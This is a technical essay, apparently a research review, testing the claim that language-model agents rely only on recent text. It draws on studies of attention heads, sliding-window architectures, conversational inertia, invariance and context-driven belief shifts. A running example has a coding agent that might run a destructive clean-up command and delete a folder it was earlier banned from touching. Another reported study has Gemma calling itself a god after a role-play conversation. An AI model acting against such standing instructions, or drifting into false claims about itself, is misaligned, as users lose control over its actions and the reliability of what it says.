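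The count also depends on the judge and the sample. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies the same thresholds to 50 government reports with a different model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It reports 3,920 key tokens, about 80 per document, and one document had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than ten key tokens because the measure is unreliable when there are very few.

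At the rate Qiao and colleagues found in government reports, an agent log of 200,000 tokens would contain about 2,800 key tokens. Most would be harmless, such as a name or figure that came up earlier. But the rate in agent logs could be quite different. One long file listing can push an instruction thousands of tokens back, which would raise the rate, while a scaffold that keeps repeating the task would lower it. Developers could measure the rate in agent logs directly. Vakilian and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's output distribution given only the last 32 tokens with its distribution given the full context. The detector does not need the true next token, so it could work during a live run. It caught 80 to 90% of the tokens identified as needing distant text by a test like Fang and colleagues'. With a context of 6,000 tokens, it added 6 to 8% to the computing time.

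The same imbalance affects training. Standard training gives every token equal weight, and *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that this may be one reason models struggle with long contexts. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with distant text. After 100 steps of further training on books, Llama-2-7B scored 46% on LongEval with this weighting and 24% with equal weights, although in some other settings the gain was small or absent. Vakilian and colleagues raised the probability of such tokens during generation, without retraining the model. Llama-3-8B's score on questions about stories rose from 24 to 32 out of 100.

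These improvements count against the local-window argument. They suggest that the original models relied too heavily on nearby text, so premise 2 described them better than it would describe a good reader. The models improved when researchers reduced that reliance. Qiao and colleagues found that further training on long documents kept improving the prediction of key tokens, with no clear sign of leveling off after about 100 billion tokens, and that the benefits carried over to agent tasks. Developers who want better agents therefore have a reason to continue this kind of training.

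A model can learn to use distant text even with equal weighting. A gain of 0.00007 nats per token is too small to notice in an average score, but it adds up to 70 million nats over a trillion training tokens, and training can reinforce whatever produces it. Trained models contain components, called attention heads, that fetch text from far back in the context.

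## How attention brings distant text into the next step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. A transformer passes its context through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer contains many attention heads. In the standard design, heads are the only components that move information from one position in the text to another. Premise 2 is therefore true of a model only if its heads bring in almost nothing that matters from outside the recent window.

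### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the context. The list starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. An attention head computes three shorter lists from it: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query works like a search term, the key is a label that search terms can match, and the value is the information the position supplies. Training determines how the head computes all three, and nobody assigns them meanings.

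To update position $t$, the head scores every position $j$ up to $t$. It multiplies the query $q_t$ and the key $k_j$ entry by entry, adds the products, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output $o_t$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

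The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the list at position $t$. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An exponential is never zero, so under full attention every earlier token has some weight and can affect the next token. Models encode the order of the tokens, and a head can learn to favor nearby ones. But a distant token whose key matches the query well can still outweigh thousands of nearer ones.

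### A small weight can decide the output

A token's influence on the output depends on both its weight and its value. Suppose one head in the coding agent helps determine whether the agent runs the clean-up command or spares the "archive" folder. Only three tokens matter here: one from the recommended command, one from the message about the full disk, and one from the ban 200,000 tokens earlier. For simplicity, let each value be a single number, and let the head's output be the log-odds of running the command, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of running it to the chance of sparing the folder.

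| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommended command | 3 | 0.705 | 1 | 0.705 |
| Full disk | 2 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.260 |
| Ban on touching "archive" | 0 | 0.035 | −100 | −3.512 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | −2.547 |

With 3.5% of the attention weight on the ban, the command has log-odds of −2.547, or a probability of 7%. Without the ban, the two recent tokens share all the weight, the output is 1, and the probability is 73%, which reverses the decision.

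A real model doesn't need one token with a value as extreme as −100. Recent tokens may have little effect on the choice, several heads may attend to the ban, and later layers can amplify a small difference.

Adding the first token of the context, with a score of 5 and a value of 0, gives that token 84% of the weight and lowers the ban's share to below 0.6%. The first token adds nothing to the sum because its value is 0, but it reduces the other tokens' weights, so the output shrinks to −0.41. Sparing the folder is still the more likely choice, at 60%.

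### Which tokens heads favor

*Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) cites several analyses of trained models in which most attention heads gave most of their weight to nearby text and only a small subset retrieved distant text. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses this split to save memory by keeping the full context only for the retrieving heads. The pattern fits Vakilian and colleagues' finding that a short paragraph of context is enough for most confident, correct predictions.

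The first token is an exception because it can receive a lot of attention weight regardless of what it means. Xiao, Tian and colleagues called such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50% of the total weight, even if it only marks the start of the text. The usual explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to 1, so when there is nothing useful to fetch, the weight must go somewhere harmless. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself.

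The details of attention sinks are still in dispute. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace sinks to a statistical difference between the first token's representation and those of other tokens, and they created sinks at other positions by reproducing that difference. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes a recent claim that sinks are not inert and carry information about the text as a whole. In any case, the first token is the most distant one in the context, so a head can put half its weight on a very distant position without using any distant content.

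Induction heads, described by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), do use earlier content. Such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a log pairs the user name "tkowalski" with the folder "ledger_07" once, that folder becomes a likely continuation the next time the name appears, even if neither name occurs in the training data. The right continuation depends on a pairing that exists only in this trajectory, however ordinary the local window looks.

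Retrieval heads are attention heads that fetch facts from far back in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), using the needle-in-a-haystack test. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, the researchers hide an answer among irrelevant passages, ask the model for it, and record which heads copy it. A head scores a point for each answer token if its highest attention weight is on that same token in the hidden passage. According to *DySCO* (2026), under 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads.

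That figure probably understates how many heads carry distant information. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the test counts only literal copying and may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a distant passage. The coding agent has to apply the ban to a command that never mentions it, which doesn't require repeating the ban word for word.

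### Models in which most layers are local

Full attention over a context of 200,000 tokens requires about 20 billion comparisons of a query with a key, for every head in every layer. Designers often reduce this number with sliding-window attention, in which the sums in the formula start at position $t-W+1$ instead of position 1 (*One Token, Many Lessons*, 2026). With a window $W$ of 128 tokens, the same context needs about 26 million comparisons.

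Many recent models use this kind of attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Examples include the designs in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), as well as Google's Gemma 3 as described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Layers with full attention | Window in the other layers |
|---|---|---:|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 of 70 | 128 tokens |
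| ZGCM-1 | 5 of 32 | 128 tokens |
| Gemma 3 4B | every sixth | 1,024 tokens |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13 of 52 | 2,048 tokens |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that keep the ratio of five local layers to one global layer, except the smallest, which has four to one. The Kimi models save computation with a different kind of layer, which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. They also add a full-attention layer after every three of these, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

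These designs lend support to the local-window argument, since much of the work of producing text evidently requires only nearby tokens. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, six out of seven layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, or roughly 96 words, yet Xiaomi trained the model on agent tasks with contexts of up to a million tokens.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) presents a method that keeps only the beginning of the context and a recent window. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, a window of 4,096 tokens scored 33.9, against 34.2 for full attention, although the answers averaged about 30,000 tokens. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the score fell to 27.7 and the average answer grew to about 48,000 tokens, two and a half times the length under full attention.

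For long mathematical reasoning, then, a few thousand recent tokens can be enough if the model can still read the question. With this method, someone has to decide in advance which distant text to keep. It would keep the coding agent's original ban, because that is at the beginning of the trajectory, but it would lose a promise the agent made halfway through the run.

The remaining full-attention layers are the main evidence against the argument. They are the most expensive part of these models on long inputs, and designers who were working hard to cut costs kept them. Xiaomi tested the trade-off for an earlier model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with different attention layouts but the same training procedure. On four long-context benchmarks, the scores were:

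| Benchmark | Full attention in all layers | Mostly local, 128 tokens | Mostly local, 512 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM-Infinite | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| RULER-32k | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |

The shorter window matched or beat full attention on all four tests and clearly beat the longer window on three of them. Xiaomi's report hypothesizes, based on its own training setup, that a very short window leaves all long-range work to the global layers, which then learn it better, whereas a 512-token window makes this division less clear. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* found a similar effect in a model that combines windows with a different kind of long-term memory. If the explanation is right, making most layers more local can make the whole model better at using distant text, so the number of local layers is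 weak evidence for or against premise 2.

The local layers in Xiaomi's test also needed an artificial sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that lets a head give little weight to all tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the version with a 128-token window scored 58.3 with the sink and 54.9 without it, while full attention scored 57.3.

The ratio of local to global layers also doesn't determine how well a model uses its context. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 91.1 at 32,000 tokens and 66.0 at 128,000. The largest Gemma 4 model, with the same five-to-one ratio, scored 96.8 and 96.4 at those lengths. Google DeepMind changed several things between the two generations, including how the global layers encode position, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

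### How far information travels through local layers

Local layers can pass information beyond one window, because they are stacked. In the first layer, a position receives information from up to $W-1$ tokens back. The positions it attends to in the second layer have already received information from $W-1$ tokens before them, and so on. After $L$ layers the greatest possible reach is

$$L(W-1)$$

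tokens, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) calculates. For the 60 local layers of MiMo-V2.6-Pro this comes to 7,620 tokens, and for the 39 in Muse Glimmer to about 80,000. Neither would reach the ban in the coding example without help from a global layer.

The practical reach is probably much shorter. Each layer mostly keeps the list of numbers it received and adds a little to it. *LT2* (2026) models this with a share $\alpha$ that stays the same, typically between 0.9 and 0.99, and assumes that heads spread their weight evenly over the window. The influence of a token at distance $d$ is then at most proportional to

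$$(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W\rceil}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the influence falls to about a thousandth over three window widths, and extra layers do not help. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that the effective reach is about one window, whatever the depth. However, a trained head need not spread its weight evenly and could concentrate it on a position that carries something important. *Thinking Outside the Box* therefore treats how much useful information reaches the later position as an empirical question.

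Designers can also build such relays on purpose. *INTRA* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restricted 28 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B to a window of 575 tokens plus the first 64 tokens. The other four layers could attend to every second block of 256 tokens across the context. After brief further training, the model retrieved 92% of hidden facts in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. However, the restriction applied only while the model processed the prompt, and the model had full attention when it generated the answer.

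In a model with some global layers, a local head may attend only to the last 128 positions, but relays can already have brought information from anywhere in the context into the lists at those positions. A head that attends only to recent positions therefore does not make premise 2 true.

### When the history makes an agent worse

Distant text can also do harm. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, ran three models through eight text environments: a maze, household chores, online shopping, crafting items from recipes, crossing a frozen lake, Hangman, and the puzzles 2048 and Rush Hour. In each round the agent reads an observation and replies with an action. The researchers compared agents that could read their full history with agents that could read only the last six rounds. They also tried clearing the history periodically. Once it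 reached twelve rounds, they deleted all but the latest one. The average scores were:

| Model | Last six rounds | Full history | Periodic clearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 54.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 48.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.0 | 64.6 | 71.1 |

Wan and colleagues measured attention in the open models to find out why a longer history hurt. As runs lengthened, the share of attention on the model's own earlier replies grew steadily, while the share on the environment's messages stayed about the same and that on the instructions shrank. Much of the attention to old replies was diagonal, meaning that the tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies. They call the model's resulting tendency to repeat itself conversational inertia and consider induction heads a plausible mechanism. In the crafting environment,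 Qwen3-8B repeated its last action 28% of the time and Llama did so 6% of the time.

In a separate maze test, the agents started from the same square with a history of either four good moves or four moves back and forth. Those four moves soon dropped out of the six-round agent's context, but after the back-and-forth history it still scored only 3.1 in runs of up to 60 steps, compared with 32.8 with periodic clearing. The early pattern presumably survived through self-conditioning, as the agent copied it into new rounds before the old ones dropped out.

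To reduce inertia, the researchers also generated two actions for the same situation, one from a long history and one from a short history, and trained the models to prefer the short-history action. Diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B fell by about 11%, and its average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing. Llama hardly changed, and it did slightly worse with full history.

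Full history helped in some tasks. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household chores and 45.5 on shopping, compared with 52.5 and 37.8 without it. Full history scored slightly lower overall because of the maze, where the model scored 62.0 with full history and 82.0 with six rounds. Across the other seven environments, full history led by 65.0 to 63.7. Old rounds add little in 2048 or Rush Hour, where each observation shows the whole board, but an agent searching a house has to remember which cupboards it has already opened.

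The "full" history was also not always complete, because the researchers capped it at 20 rounds for the frozen lake and 2048, and at 50 for chores that could run to 120. All three models are small by current standards, and more capable models may copy themselves less or make better use of their records.

Premise 2 implies that deleting the older rounds should make almost no difference, but for two of the models it changed the average by about ten points. The older text clearly influenced the agents' actions, mostly for the worse, since agents that read only recent rounds did better on average. An advocate might welcome that result, and deleting older text does make an agent depend on less history. But the six-round agents still had their instructions, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that clearing can cause failures when a task depends on something early in the run.

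A plain token window test supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B with a method that keeps only the first four tokens and the most recent 2,048. It averaged 54.6, no better than full history. They attribute this partly to the method splitting rounds in half. It may also have cut off the instructions, which were longer than four tokens.

### What attention maps leave open

Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor results. They measured attention in the final layer and averaged it over all heads, which would hide a few specialized heads that behaved differently. In Qwen3-8B, earlier replies received only 9% of attention on average, and the diagonal part was 2%. As in the three-token example, such small shares could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Their training experiment is better evidence because scores rose as diagonal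 attention fell, but the training may also have changed other things in the model that affect its choices.

The share of attention that tokens receive also depends on which other tokens a layer can attend to. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested this in Gemma 4 with questions about images. When an image took up about 1,080 tokens, the text before it lay outside the local layers' window, and the image received 51 to 60% of the question's attention in those layers. Shrinking the image to 261 tokens brought the earlier text into the window. The image's share then fell to between 14 and 19%, and the earlier text received 37 to 49%. Much of the image's original share was therefore due to the heads being unable to attend to the earlier text.

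Removing text and observing what the model does is a more direct test than reading its attention weights. *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026) reports a small test of this kind with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to retrieve facts from contexts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. With full attention, the model produced the right first token in 27 of 45 trials. When the researchers restricted its attention to 97 selected positions, it was right in 8 trials, because the selection left out positions it needed.

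Removing distant text also has a weakness, because it shortens the context and changes the position of the remaining text. The six-round agents in the inertia study differed from the full-history agents in both respects. A cleaner experiment would keep the window and the total length fixed and change only the content of the distant text.

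## Whether the same window gets the same response in different surroundings

Premise 2 can be tested. If the model's next output depends only on the window, its next-token probabilities should be identical when two different histories of the same length precede the same window. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define this property precisely, prove what follows from it, and test two kinds of small model that differ only in whether they have it by construction.

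### Observation functions and invariance

An observation function $\Pi$ takes a whole sequence and returns the part that a predictor may read. It could keep only the last $k$ tokens, or it could keep everything, which describes an ordinary model with full attention. The definition requires only that applying $\Pi$ a second time changes nothing, so $\Pi(\Pi(x))=\Pi(x)$. Keeping the last $k$ tokens meets this requirement because a second application returns the same $k$ tokens.

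Let $f$ be a rule that picks a next token for every sequence. It is invariant under $\Pi$ if sequences with the same visible part always get the same next token:

$$\Pi(x)=\Pi(x')\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x').$$

Yang and colleagues require this when $x$ is a training sequence and $x'$ is any sequence, so their definition concerns a training window that appears in new surroundings.

Language models output probabilities, so a practical test has to tolerate small differences. For a window $w$ and two histories $u$ and $v$ of equal length, one could require

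$$D\big(p(\cdot\mid u,w)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid v,w)\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. If premise 2 were exactly true, the divergence would be zero for every window and every pair of histories. One pair with a large divergence refutes the premise for that window. Many pairs with small ones only make it more plausible, because nobody can try every history.

### The optimist's theorem

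The local-window argument has a rigorous version, which is Proposition 7 in the same paper. Suppose the right next token depends only on the window, so that some rule $g$ gives the right answer as $g(\Pi(x))$. Suppose also that a model $\hat f$ is right on every training sequence and invariant. Then it is right on every sequence whose window occurred in training, however long or strange the rest may be. If $x'$ is the new sequence and $x$ is a training sequence with the same window,

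$$\hat f(x')=\hat f(x)=g(\Pi(x))=g(\Pi(x')).$$

The model is invariant, so it gives the same answer for $x$ and $x'$. That answer is right for $x$ because the model fits its training data, and it is also right for $x'$ because the windows are identical. The proof does not use the length of $x'$.

The assumptions are demanding, however, because the window has to recur exactly and most windows of a useful length are new. An advocate would therefore have to extend the result to similar windows and again assume that the model generalizes well.

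The right answer must also depend only on the window. In the coding example, two runs could have the same last few thousand tokens even though only one started with the ban on touching "archive". The right command differs between them, so an invariant model will get one of them wrong.

### How a shortcut breaks invariance

Even when the window contains everything relevant, training may not produce an invariant model. Theorem 8 explains why in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule in some fixed code. Many rules fit any finite set of training data, and learning algorithms tend to choose simple ones. Yang and colleagues idealize this tendency as a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits.

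The shortest rule may not be the intended one. Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training strings have at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits all the training data and may be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the blocks, but it is a shortcut, because it wrongly rejects 000111.

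A model that reads the whole sequence has more material for building shortcuts. The theorem compares a rule that reads the whole sequence with the shortest window-only rule that fits the training data. If the whole-sequence rule also fits the data and is shorter, it cannot be invariant, meaning that it must give at least one window different responses in different surroundings.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the whole-sequence rule is invariant. A window presented by itself has the same visible part as the training sequence it came from, so the rule must give it the same correct answer. Since this holds for every training sequence, the rule also works when it is given only windows. That would make it a window rule shorter than the shortest window rule, which is impossible. So the model must get at least one training sequence right in full but give a different answer when it is given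 only the window.

The failure thus occurs on a passage the model has already handled correctly. But the theorem guarantees only one such passage, and nobody can compute these description lengths for a real network, so it is little help in estimating how often the problem arises. Yang and colleagues also construct a learner that breaks invariance without meeting the condition, so the condition is not necessary.

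The local-window argument is stronger if the training data include every window as a separate example. The condition then cannot be met, because a rule that uses the whole sequence would also have to get each window right on its own. A large text corpus does contain many short passages in several different surroundings.

Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because two models can look equally good until the window's surroundings change. On new samples from the training distribution, the error guarantee for a learner that reads everything is at most roughly a constant factor worse than for one that reads only the window.

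### Small transformers on arithmetic expressions

Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of whole-number results. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The models wrote out the computation step by step, opening a subproblem for each inner function and returning its value.

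One model read the full trace of this work. The other, a recursive model, read only the current subproblem. When it finished an inner subproblem, only the answer went back to the outer one. Both had 6 layers and about 10.65 million parameters, and both trained on the same expressions, none of whose traces exceeded 595 tokens. The researchers then tested them on longer traces:

| Trace length as a multiple of 595 tokens | Accuracy reading the current subproblem | Accuracy reading the full trace |
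|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2.0 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.0–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5–3.0 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5.0 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A longer trace consists mostly of more subproblems of the same small kinds. The recursive model handled them well, while the full-trace model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing a digit. The recursive model's decline on the longest traces also fits the theory, because some of its subproblems there exceeded 115 tokens, the longest in training. Excluding the expressions that contain those subproblems raises its accuracy on the longest traces from 76.4% to 85.0%.

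The full-trace model may have collapsed because of how it encoded position rather than because it learned a shortcut. These transformers learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. The full-trace model never saw positions far beyond 595 in training, so it could not learn useful numbers for them, whereas the recursive model's short contexts rarely reached a new position. A model that fails for this reason is still not invariant, since it gives the same subproblem a different answer later in the trace. But the cause would be one way of encoding position, and large models usually use others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the length results do not identify what the full-trace model learned.

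### Planted shortcuts

They therefore ran more experiments with a misleading cue planted in the training data. In one, the expressions had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z was a long inner computation with result $z$. They chose Y so that the final answer always equaled $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which reduces to 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model that reads the full trace can copy the 3, but the recursive model reads only the 1 and the 2 at the last step, so it has to add them.

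For the test, the researchers changed Y. With Y equal to 5, the right answer becomes 6, but copying still gives 3. The full-trace model had scored 100% on new expressions like those in training. On the changed expressions, it scored 7.0% and gave the copied value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model scored 87.3%.

The researchers built six such cues and tested each on 300 changed expressions. When the cue was reliable, the full-trace model scored at least 99.7%. When it was not, the model's accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%, and it gave the answer the cue suggested in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. These results are better evidence for shortcuts than the length test is, because the inner computations generally came from the same distribution in training and testing, which makes untrained positions an unlikely explanation.

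One cue was whether the answer token came at an even or odd position in the trace. Using this cue requires only a count of the preceding tokens, not their content. When the researchers reversed the relation between the cue and the answer, accuracy fell to 9.7%. The length of a history alone can therefore influence a model's answer if length was informative in training.

Another cue was the sum of the last three inner results. Those results are close to the answer, so a window in the usual sense, the most recent tokens, would probably include them. The recursive model's window was the current subproblem, which can leave out very recent text and keep older text. With the cue in recent tokens, the full-trace model scored 1.0%. A model could thus satisfy premise 2 by relying only on recent text and still learn the wrong rule from it.

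The experiments have limits. The models were about 750 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers trained them from scratch on one kind of synthetic data in which the planted cue always worked. Few accidental cues would be that reliable across a large and varied corpus. The tasks also suited the recursive model because everything outside the current subproblem was irrelevant, whereas an agent often needs information from outside the subproblem it is working on.

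### Padding the context of pretrained models

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) came close to testing invariance directly on large pretrained models. They split short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into evidence and a question, then added irrelevant text. With essays between the evidence and the question, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite both word for word for 970 of 1,000 knowledge questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

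In another version, the researchers put the evidence right before the question, so the last stretch of text contained the entire problem. Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount. If premise 2 were true for a window of that size, the padding would have made no difference.

Results for commercial models varied. With 30,000 blank spaces between the evidence and the question, Claude 3.5's score on the knowledge questions fell by 67.6 points and GPT-4o's by 1.0, while Gemini's score on school mathematics rose by 6.2. A run of 30,000 spaces is itself unfamiliar text, so these tests change both the surroundings and the familiarity of the input.

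Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from that of content. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Length and the statement's position stayed fixed, and only the other text changed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with contexts of about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was between 96% and 100% when the other text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Accuracy was between 11% and 21% when the other text was statements of the same form about rivers and other things, each with its own code.

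The kind of filler mattered for knowledge questions too. At 4,096 tokens, ordinary filler lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank spaces lowered it to 36.0%. Du and colleagues had also hidden the filler from attention, leaving only a gap in the position numbers, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced that result, but found that in the retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. The gap itself probably disrupts the model, since training contains nothing like it.

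For this small model and simple task, irrelevant text barely changed the response, but relevant text changed it substantially. Most of the loss came from contexts that gave the same river a second code. Across five models and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats without such a conflicting statement and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. Part of this loss is not a fault, because uncertainty is reasonable when the context gives two codes for one river and no hint about which is right.

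These results help the advocate less than they may appear to, because long agent runs are full of text that competes with the relevant text, such as old versions of a file, abandoned plans and superseded instructions. All five models also had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and Liu leaves open whether length alone harms reasoning.

### The same question after a conversation

The same comparison applies to a model's stated views and choice of actions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's answer, or in the tool it calls, when the same query comes after accumulated context instead of on its own. If the query is the window, a belief shift means that the same window gets a different response in different surroundings.

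Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes both in answers and inside the model. They asked Gemma 3 27B balanced sets of yes/no questions, with nothing before them or after a conversation. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The percentages of answers that the researchers counted as factual were:

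| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of the answers "yes" and "no" to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions. After the conversations, the classifier still worked on general questions, but its classifications flipped on questions related to the conversation. The model now represented false answers to those questions much as it had earlier represented true ones.

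The researchers wanted the classifier to detect which answer was true, not which answer the context called for. They therefore included training examples with a prompt announcing "opposite day", on which the model should reverse its answers. After three exchanges of this kind, accuracy on general facts dropped from 99.0% to 11.8% because the model followed the instruction. Even with these examples in the classifier's training, the flips after the longer conversations remained.

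The researchers inserted both conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them, but a conversation that Gemma really held gave similar results. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories produced much weaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is probably playing a role that the conversation suggests, and that its underlying knowledge has not changed.

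The flips were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version. The 4-billion version showed little change, possibly because it follows long contexts less well. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it gives no evidence that the effect disappears with scale.

The study used few conversations, which the researchers chose partly because they were dramatic. It measured the internal representations after the answer was in the text, so it cannot show that the representations caused the answer. The fixed window was only a question and a one-word answer, so the experiment refutes invariance only for a window of a few dozen tokens. An advocate who allows a window of several thousand tokens could say that much of the conversation was inside it.

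### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied how surroundings change the way a model treats single words. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they took a random walk from neighbor to neighbor and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. The model had to predict a valid next word, meaning a neighbor of the last word on the grid, and it could infer the grid only from the list.

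Early in the walk, the model's internal representations of the words reflected their ordinary meanings. As the list grew, the representations shifted, and in a two-dimensional plot of the later layers the words formed a pattern resembling the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer and on opposite sides in a later one. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the normal weekly order still dominated the representations, though the new order was also present. The model nonetheless learned to predict by the new order.

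*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduced the grid experiment and offers a simpler explanation. An induction head can solve the task by predicting the words that followed the current one earlier in the walk. The model's accuracy, measured as the total probability it gave to valid next words, reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Switching off the 4 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy to about 60%, and switching off the 32 strongest reduced it to about 40%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

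The grid pattern may be a by-product of heads that mix each word's representation with that of the word just before it, which in this task is always a neighbor on the grid. Mixing 16 random lists of numbers with their neighbors' lists just once produced a similar pattern. This favors the local-window argument, because a striking change in the model's representations can come partly from a head that attends to the previous token.

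The predictions are harder to explain that way. On a four-by-four grid, a random walk returns to a given word every 12 to 24 steps on average, so the last hundred words usually contain several earlier visits to the current word. Those hundred words look much the same after 200 words as after 1,000. A model that depended only on them should predict about equally well at both points, but accuracy kept rising with the length of the walk.

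Other studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used walks on two competing graphs and found that the model could represent both at once. Copying internal states from one run into another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. They take these results as evidence that induction circuits operate alongside genuine inference about structure. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found similar rearrangements of representations in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, but the models often could not use the new structure for other tasks. A change in representations is therefore weaker evidence against premise 2 than a change in output.

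### When the response should change

An advocate of long runs can welcome much of this sensitivity. The right response to "delete it" depends on whether the conversation has been about a temporary file or the only copy of a contract. Park and colleagues give the example of a new product called "strawberry", where a model ought to stop treating the word as the name of a fruit. Lampinen and colleagues describe adaptation to context as a double-edged sword, since the same ability may help a model answer questions about a long document and mislead it in a strange conversation.

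Premise 2 is therefore false for short windows, but a response that depends on the surroundings is not necessarily bad. The opposite-day answers were false, as the user had requested. In the coding example, developers want the agent's behavior to change because of the ban on touching "archive" but not because of 100,000 tokens of routine test results.

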